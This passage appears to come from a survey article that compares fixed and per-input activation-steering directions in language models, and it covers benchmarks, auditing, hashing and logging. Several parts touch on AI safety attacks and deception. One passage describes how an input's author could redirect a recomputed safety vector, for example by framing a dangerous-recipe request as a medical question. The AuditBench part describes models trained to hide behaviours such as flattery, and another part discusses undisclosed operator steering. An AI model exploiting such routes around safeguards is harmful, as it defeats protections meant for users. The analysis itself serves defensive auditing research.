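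Accuracy also doesn't show how many correct answers steering made wrong. A gain of 1.9 points is 18 more correct answers, but steering could have corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 60 and spoiled 42. Only a question-by-question comparison would show which happened.

The recomputed direction was more sensitive to steering strength than the fixed ones, as expected from the noise argument, although Ieong and colleagues tested this only on Voxtral. Their tests of how many problems to average also fit that argument. The fixed speech direction improved steadily up to about 40 problems and then levelled off, while the text direction was close to its best after only ten.

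The comparison changed the source of the directions as well as whether they were averaged. The recomputed direction came from the test question itself, while both fixed directions came from a separate set of mathematics problems. Averaging the test questions' own differences would have isolated the effect of averaging. If that average had also matched the recomputed direction, there would be a much stronger case for treating variation between questions as noise.

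### A comparison of 23 methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares many more methods, but not the same direction with and without averaging. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including the difference of means, HyperSteer, FLAS, prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers tested these methods on two sizes of Gemma 2 with 500 concepts, using 72 contrast pairs per concept. Full fine-tuning took so much compute that they tested it on only 20 concepts.

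A judge model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers also measured eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in fluency, relevance, general knowledge and mathematics, and changes in social bias and in resistance to jailbreaks. Any activation steering method that made answers express the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. This held for both model sizes and for both fixed and recomputed directions. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

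Yang and colleagues also tested whether steering still works when the user writes in another language. They tuned each method's strength on English prompts and kept it fixed for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows selected results for the smaller model. The first two columns of figures give the gain in concept expression, and the next two give the loss in relevance to the user's request, also on a scale of 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained in the other languages.

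| Method | What depends on the input | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| A-PSR | Strength | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | Nothing | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| HyperSteer | Direction | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |
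| Difference of means | Nothing | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS | Direction | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

Recomputing the direction didn't make steering more robust to a change of language. In English, FLAS had the second-largest concept gain in the table, but it lost more than half of that gain in the other languages. HyperSteer kept its concept gain, but its answers became much less relevant. Both methods steer with a trained network, which may fail on inputs unlike its training data. The difference of means had the same small concept gain in every language, though it too made answers less relevant.

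A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly and kept nearly all of its improvement. It uses trained directions at every layer and varies only how strongly it applies them to each token. Its results suggest that adapting the strength can be enough, although its training and use of every layer may explain them just as well.

These results also qualify Jin and colleagues' claim that FLAS is the first trained method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. In the English part of the language test, FLAS expressed concepts slightly more strongly than prompting but lost six times as much relevance. The two studies used different training examples and prompts, so they don't directly contradict each other.

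SteerScope's design may put some fixed directions at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, where HyperSteer and FLAS were trained, but an averaged direction might work better at another layer. In the language test, they also used one strength per method for all concepts, although fixed directions often need a different strength for each concept. None of the suite's 15 measures counts the inputs on which steering moves the model the wrong way, so the results can't show which approach fails on fewer inputs.

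### Better activations can look like a better method

Methods that recompute the direction often take activations from different text or a different position than the fixed direction they are compared with, and this difference alone can change the result. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports tests that varied only the source of the activations. The tests covered 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

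The average success rate was 0.198 when the activations came from all the tokens of an answer that showed the behaviour. It was 0.476 when they came from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour but contained no answer. The researchers computed and added the vectors the same way in both cases. The difference in success rate is larger than most of the gains that studies attribute to adapting the direction.

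Some of the advantage of a recomputed direction may therefore come from the position its activations are taken from. Ieong and colleagues, for example, use the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. A fixed direction can use the same position. The activation-source study tests a method called tail subtraction, which starts with a prompt that makes the behaviour likely. It subtracts the activation for the final part of the prompt alone from the activation for the whole prompt, then averages the result over many examples. For directions based on means, this raised the success rate across the three models to 0.71, from 0.51 with ordinary contrast examples.

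These success rates are the best the researchers found across many layers and strengths, so a system with preset values would probably succeed less often. But the comparison shows that a fixed direction can improve substantially without adapting to the input. Comparing a recomputed direction from the end of the prompt with a fixed direction from finished answers therefore can't show whether the difference comes from recomputing the direction or from where it was taken.

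### Why not just use the prompt?

Building a direction from contrast prompts requires an instruction that produces the behaviour, so the simplest alternative to steering is to leave that instruction in the prompt. In the audio study, the cue to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 39.6% to 54.5% on its own. Steering added another 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the method.

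Steering may be more useful when a model doesn't follow the instruction well. The recomputed direction helped most on Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3, where the cue alone raised accuracy by only 3.2 and 0.5 points. The cue added more than 25 points on Phi4-mm and Qwen2.5, and recomputing the direction raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Phi4-mm and lowered it by 0.1 points on Qwen2.5. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit Ieong and colleagues' explanation that steering reinforces an instruction the model only partly follows.

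Prompting is also an alternative to fixed directions. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of conversations, news and scientific articles in 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for a positive summary raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. A fixed direction raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

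Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but steering at strengths above 2 made the models invent facts and repeat themselves. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality. This combination also avoids computing a direction for each request, so a test of recomputed directions should include it as well as the prompt alone.

The methods also differ in how much computation each request needs. The table shows how many tokens a model processes for a 200-token prompt, a 20-token instruction and a 300-token answer.

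| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| No steering, or a fixed direction | 500 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 520 |
| Direction recomputed from two contrast prompts | 920 |
| Majority vote over three answers, with the instruction | 1,560 |

The two contrast prompts account for the extra 420 tokens in the third row. The delay grows proportionally less than the token count, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. The extra computation is small when prompts are short and answers are long, but it can nearly triple the total when the prompt contains a long document and the answer is short.

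Ieong and colleagues compared recomputing with a majority vote over three answers, which also takes extra computation. Recomputing was more accurate on three of the four models and averaged 56.3% against 54.2%. This makes it a reasonable use of extra computation, but fixed directions gave similar gains in the same study without any extra runs. A trained predictor such as Learn-to-Steer also avoids most of the extra computation.

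### An experiment that would decide the question

The published results for Learn-to-Steer, HyperSteer, FLAS and the audio models are averages, so they don't show how many inputs each method fails on. The closest to a count of failures is the small test of making Gemma write German, in which the averaged vector worked on more prompts than vectors computed for each prompt. But that test doesn't measure how often steering moves the model away from German, because a vector can fail to produce German without doing that.

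A decisive experiment would change only whether the differences are averaged:

1. Choose some behaviours that call for the same response to every input and others that take several forms, such as refusing and referring. Use open-ended questions, so that an answer letter can't affect the result.
2. For each input, build a contrast from instructions that don't reveal the correct answer. Compute its difference at the same layer and token position for every input.
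3. Steer each input with its own difference, with the average difference of all the other inputs, with the average for its type of input, and with the difference of one other input chosen at random. Scale all the vectors to the same length.
4. Choose the strength for each method on separate inputs, then keep it fixed. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering under realistic conditions, uses this rule to prevent researchers from retuning the strength for each test.
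5. Run the same inputs without steering, with the instruction left in the prompt, and with the instruction and the average direction together.
6. For each input, record whether the behaviour became more or less likely and by how much. Where this requires a judge, generate several answers with and without steering, because a single pair of answers can differ by chance.

The random input's difference in step 3 is the most informative control. It is as noisy as the input's own difference but contains nothing specific to that input, so comparing the two shows whether the input's own difference carries useful information.

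| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| An input's own difference causes the fewest reversals | Inputs need their own directions |
| The average for the type does as well as the input's own difference, and both beat the overall average | A few stored directions are enough |
| An input's own difference does no better than a random input's, and the overall average beats both | The variation is mostly noise |
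| The instruction in the prompt causes fewer reversals than any vector | Steering isn't the best tool for this behaviour |

The experiment would need more inputs than most of the tests so far. Suppose the average direction reverses 30% of inputs, recomputing reverses 25%, and the two methods disagree on a quarter of the inputs. The experiment would then need about 800 inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The datasets that Tan and colleagues used have 1,000 questions each, so an experiment of this size is practical for many behaviours, although the questions would have to be open-ended.

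## What can be checked and recorded under each approach

Even if a steering method works reliably, people who did not build it may need to check what it does and later find out what it did in a particular case. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define auditability as the principle that an AI agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after execution. They want developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces. This list does not include changes to activations, so a log could meet it in full and still omit the steering.

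For steering, the definition comes down to four tasks:

1. Identify exactly what the system added to the activations.
2. Test it before anyone relies on it.
3. Attribute its effect to the concept it is named after, rather than to something else it does.
4. Reconstruct a single case afterwards.

An auditor can easily check whether a fixed direction has changed. They compute a hash of the vector, a short code that changes if any of its numbers change, and later compare it with the hash of the vector in use. Attribution is much harder, even when the auditor has the vector.

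### SteerCheck's audit of a fixed vector

Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) did the fullest audit of a fixed direction so far. They used Contrastive Activation Addition to build a vector against sycophancy for Qwen3-14B, and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 questions. Before looking at the results, they set the pass criteria and recorded a hash of every direction, so that nobody could later swap in a vector that happened to do better.

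A fair comparison needs vectors that disturb the model equally. Luo and colleagues measured disturbance on neutral prompts, as the average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering. For small steps it is approximately

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where c is the steering strength and F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. If a step in one direction moves the output ten times as far as an equal step in another, the first vector needs only a tenth of the strength. They tuned each vector until κ lay between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the test scores.

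They compared the vector with 320 directions from each of three families, which makes 960 interventions:

- random directions, unrelated to the concept
- random directions within the eight axes along which activations vary most
- sign-randomised directions, which they built by reversing each per-input difference with a probability of one half and then averaging.

The third family uses the same data and method as the real vector, but scrambles which member of each pair counts as positive. The real vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. The table compares the families, and passing requires a p-value below 0.01.

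| Comparison family | 95th percentile of effects | Vectors that did at least as well | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Main axes | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The vector clearly had more effect than random directions, but it narrowly failed the test against sign-randomised ones. Four of those did as well as the vector, and it would have passed if only two had.

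Luo and colleagues also tested the vector on the questions that steering affected worst, by comparing the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions. With the real vector this was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction despite the large average gain. The vector failed this part of the test against all three families. The p-value of 0.97 against random directions implies that about 310 of the 320 did better. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how often a good vector would pass this part.

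A vector for continuing English text in French passed fully in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector against toxic language passed fully in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, slightly relaxing the assumption that each difference was equally likely to point either way overturned all three passes.

### How much of each difference lies along the mean

The four sign-randomised vectors that did better than the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies of it. A quarter of the family had a cosine above 0.5. Luo and colleagues traced this to a property of the contrast pairs, which they call A:

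A = √(Σ(dᵢ · u)² / Σ|dᵢ|²)

Here dᵢ are the per-input differences and u is the vector of length 1 along their mean. A² is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along the mean. For the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the mean is (3, 0) and the share is 9/10, so A is 0.95. For (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the share is 1/10, so A is 0.32.

When random signs scramble n differences, their average typically has a component along u of size √(Σ(dᵢ · u)²)/n and a total length of √(Σ|dᵢ|²)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives A, so A is roughly the standard deviation of the cosines between the scrambled vectors and the real one. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce A, because n cancels. In the Qwen test, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. In the noise model, A is about 1/√(1 + s²), so 0.606 corresponds to a noise variance of only 1.7.

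The more constant a concept's direction is, the less this comparison can show. If every input gave the same difference, A would be 1 and each scrambled vector would be either the original or its exact opposite. About half of them would tie with the real vector, which would then fail. Reversing exactly half of the differences avoids the problem because the shared part cancels. Luo and colleagues did this within each block of 16 pairs when they tested the French and toxicity vectors, which may have helped those vectors pass. They also stress that a high A doesn't make the p-value wrong, though it limits which alternatives the comparison can rule out.

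The researchers had kept the random seed, so they could regenerate all 960 directions and compare each one's effect with its cosine similarity to the real vector.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The sign of the direction matters, since the exact opposite of the real vector lowered the score by 3.90. But a vector with a cosine of only 0.30 to the real one had almost three quarters of its effect, and perpendicular directions had more than a quarter. The effect of the perpendicular directions probably comes from disturbing the model at all, since a random direction and its opposite are equally likely. These figures describe one behaviour at one layer of one model, but they agree with the proof that behaviour alone can't identify a steering vector. An auditor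 who has the vector knows exactly what the system added but may not know why it worked.

### When the name doesn't fit the effect

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a vector that seems to reduce sycophancy might simply make the model disagree. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. A vector that makes the model more truthful should improve its answers to the first prompt without making its answers to the second worse.

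The experiment covered two models and two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, so all four would have passed a test that included only mistaken users. But in three of them, steering also lowered the score by more than the permitted margin when the user was right, which suggests that the model had become more likely to contradict the user whether or not the user was right.

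The vector's apparent effect depended on how the researchers measured it. With automatic scores, the only combination that passed was a Qwen one. But when people rated freely written answers, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by less than 2 percentage points in Qwen and by 17 points in DeepSeek, where it did not hurt answers to users who were right.

### From a vector to a rule

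SteerCheck covers only fixed vectors, so how to audit recomputing methods must be inferred from their design. An auditor would have to check the rule that turns inputs into vectors. In a model with activations of width 4,096, a fixed direction consists of 4,096 numbers, whereas Learn-to-Steer's predictor has about 823,000, or 200 times as many. At 16 bits per number, the predictor takes up only 1.6 megabytes, and a hash identifies its file as reliably as it identifies a single vector. If the direction comes from contrast prompts, the rule consists of the prompt templates, the code that extracts the activations and the language model itself. An auditor can read the templates, which is an advantage over any list of numbers.

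A rule that produces a different vector for each input is harder to test before use than a fixed vector. SteerCheck examined one vector using 962 steered runs through the test questions: one with the vector itself, one with its opposite and 960 for comparison. The rule has no single vector to test this way. An auditor can run it on a sample of inputs and examine the resulting vectors, but the findings apply only to inputs that resemble the sample.

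The design of a small predictor does allow some guarantees. Learn-to-Steer's vectors all combine the same 100 directions with a constant, so each can be written as

g = b + t₁w₁ + … + t₁₀₀w₁₀₀

where b and the w's are fixed and each t lies between −1 and 1. For any direction u of length 1, the push along u is therefore never less than

b · u − (|w₁ · u| + … + |w₁₀₀ · u|)

Suppose u is a refusal direction and b pushes 5 units along it. If each of the other 100 terms can change the push by at most 0.04, the total is always at least 1, so no input can make the predictor push the activation away from refusal. If each can change it by up to 0.1, the lower bound is −5, and an input that reverses the push may exist. An auditor can calculate these bounds without running the language model. They are cautious, because there may be no real input that produces the worst combination. They also describe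 only how the activation moves, and later layers may respond differently to the same movement in different contexts.

### The input's author can influence the direction

A recomputed direction also gives some control to whoever writes the input, whether that is the user or someone whose web page an agent reads. Casper and Mindermann describe how hidden instructions in outside content can hijack an agent's plans. If the system recomputes its safety vector from that content, the attacker may be able to change the safeguard too. For example, someone could phrase a request for a dangerous recipe as a medical question, hoping the system steers towards recommending a doctor instead of refusing.

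A user can't change a fixed direction this way, but an attacker can still search for anti-steerable inputs. Because the direction never changes, any they find will keep working.

### Limits on length and angle

Before adding a recomputed vector v, an operator could limit its length, its angle from an approved mean direction m, or both. Limiting the angle means requiring a minimum cosine between v and m.

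Limiting a vector's length gives only rough control over the largest possible disturbance, because vectors of the same length can change the output by very different amounts. A limit on KL divergence would be more meaningful, but it would require at least one extra calculation with the steered model for each request.

An angle limit still lets a vector differ substantially from m. With a minimum cosine of 0.8, a vector of length 1 can have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to m, and with a minimum of 0.5, that component can be 0.87. Even a tight limit doesn't guarantee similar steering, since Azizi and colleagues changed how well a vector steered while keeping its cosine with the original above 0.97.

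A tight limit also tends to defeat the purpose of recomputing. In the earlier example of averaging refusals and referrals, the mean had a cosine of only 0.32 with the referral direction, so a minimum of 0.5 would forbid the pure referral vector, which is the kind recomputing is supposed to provide. If the noise variance is 9, a difference from a single pair has an expected cosine of 0.32 with the mean even when the mean is right, so the same minimum would also reject most vectors because of noise alone.

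Approving a separate mean for each type of response avoids the first problem, and the approved means can be stored as a pool. If a system picks one of five stored vectors for each answer, an auditor can hash and test all five in advance. The input still determines which vector is used, so the auditor should also test each vector on inputs that call for one of the others. With five types of input, there are 25 combinations to test in all.

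Mixing stored vectors makes the audit harder but still possible. If the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the push along any direction stays between the smallest and largest push that any stored vector gives alone. Methods such as IDEEA, which choose separately at many places in the model, lose most of this advantage.

### What a log would take up

Recording one vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bytes, so recording one per request for a million requests takes about 8 gigabytes. The table compares the methods for an answer of 300 tokens.

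| Method | Stored once | Logged per request | Logged per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction and strength | 8 KB | Identifier only | Very little |
| Fixed direction, strength set at each token | 8 KB and a classifier | 0.6 KB | 0.6 GB |
| Pool of five directions in each of 64 attention heads, chosen at each token | 80 KB | 7 KB | 7 GB |
| Predictor, one vector per request | 1.6 MB | 8 KB | 8 GB |
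| New vector at each token | Depends on the method | 2.5 MB | 2.5 TB |

The need for storage is a weak argument against recomputing the direction once per request, but a stronger one against methods like FLAS, which change the activation differently at every token.

An operator could instead keep the input, the model version and the hash of the rule, and recompute the vector on request. This saves space, but different hardware can round numbers differently, and privacy rules may require the operator to delete the input. Logging the vector also raises privacy problems, because the vector comes from the input and may reveal something about it. Casper and Mindermann point out that logs can attract attackers, so operators need to secure them separately and make any tampering detectable.

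### How auditors use fixed vectors

Auditors also steer models themselves, in order to examine them. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested whether models' decisions depend on gender or race. Their audit has six steps:

1. Describe the setting, such as a bank that uses a model to assess loan applicants.
2. State the requirement, such as that gender must not affect the result.
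3. Write test cases that don't mention the protected attribute.
4. Compute a steering vector for that attribute from separate texts.
5. Steer the model by different amounts while it decides each case.
6. Check whether the decisions change by more than a permitted amount.

In step 5 they first remove whatever the activation h already contains along the vector, then add a set amount:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

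Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, ρ is the existing component relative to neutral text, and λ runs from −1 to 1. The model's sensitivity is the slope of the decision against λ. Every applicant gets the same direction, and only the size of the shift depends on the starting point. If the direction also changed with each applicant, the auditor couldn't tell whether a different result came from the applicant or from the vector.

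For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender in a credit application altered the predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points. The steering test gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with men more likely to receive the worse rating, and a second vector built from other texts gave 4.8. Cyberey and colleagues then tried applications with names used only for men or only for women and found a gap of 4.3 points in the same direction. Steering had detected a dependence on gender that changing the stated gender missed and that realistic inputs could trigger.

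The results on criminal trials are less clear. Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, had a sensitivity of 19.7 points towards convicting when steered along a race vector from "white" to "black". A second race vector gave only 4.6 points. But when the prompt explicitly stated the defendant's race, the model was 14.7 points less likely to convict Black defendants. Cyberey and colleagues think the model associates some dialect sentences in their data with a different group from the one they are labelled with. Sensitivity to an internal direction doesn't reliably predict how a model will treat people described in its inputs, so an auditor needs to check the result with actual inputs.

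Steering can also mislead an auditor who is searching for unknown problems. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, but in only 22.3% when it could also steer the model with a fixed honesty vector. The steered models often generated false confessions, and the agent followed these false leads. The best tool raised success to 58.0% by generating varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, which required no access to activations.

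Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, later doubled the discovery rate on AuditBench, also with a single honesty direction. They steer only those tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a threshold. In one version, an activation with component ρ along the direction v̂ and threshold m becomes

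h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

and otherwise stays the same. With a threshold of 2 and a strength of 1, a component of 0.5 moves to 3.5, its mirror image on the other side. The two teams also built their vectors differently, so the threshold may not explain the whole contrast. But two tools that both go by the name of a fixed honesty direction had opposite effects on an audit, which is a good reason to record the rule for applying a vector along with the vector itself.

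### Steering that nobody discloses

All of these audits require access to the model's internals. Someone who sees only the answers may not know that the operator steers the model. Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that outputs alone can't show which part of a system causes a bias. Suppose an assistant recommends brand A 70% of the time and brand B 30%. The model may have learned these probabilities in training. Or the model may give the brands equal probability, while the operator's software adds log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 to the logit of A and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 to the logit of B. Both explanations predict the same output probabilities, so no number of test questions can distinguish them.

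Camargo proves this for changes to the logits, which can produce any probabilities over the tokens to which the model assigns nonzero probability. A steering vector is less flexible, and a fixed one has to account for the answers in every context. An outsider with a copy of the unsteered model could therefore look for a single vector that explains how the steered answers differ from the unsteered ones across many prompts. If the direction were recomputed for each input, there would be no such vector to find. Even a good match would not prove that the operator used that vector, because other vectors or further training could have the same effect.

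Camargo's paper proposes a safeguard against secret steering, though it does not claim that companies steer their models this way. The operator's secure hardware would sign a statement containing the time and the hashes of the model, the steering policy, the sampling settings and the code. A signed log would record every change to the policy. If the direction is fixed, the policy's hash covers the vector itself. If the direction is recomputed for each input, the hash covers only the rule for computing it, so an auditor also needs a record of each vector. In either case, the statement proves that the system ran the declared policy, but people still have to judge whether that policy is acceptable.

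### What a logged vector can show

Defenders of recomputed directions can reply that a log entry for a fixed vector shows only that steering was on, because the vector is the same for every request. A logged recomputed vector shows how the system steered a particular request and how that differed from its steering of other requests.

Suppose a model refuses to answer a medical question. If the steering direction was recomputed for that input, an investigator can compare the logged vector with the average vectors for refusing and for referring. If it is closer to the refusal vector, the rule chose the wrong direction. Otherwise, the fault is more likely to be in the strength or in how the later layers responded. The investigator can then generate several answers to the same question without steering, several with the logged vector, and several with the average referral vector. A similar replay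 with a fixed direction shows whether steering caused the refusal, but there is no per-input choice of direction to examine.

This helps reconstruct a case, provided the operator also keeps the input and the exact model, but it doesn't help with attribution. After 962 runs, Luo and colleagues still could not establish that their vector worked through the concept it was named after, and a vector used only once will rarely get that much scrutiny. The log also comes too late to prevent harm. That may be acceptable for a refused medical question, which the user can ask again, but not for an agent that deletes files or sends money.
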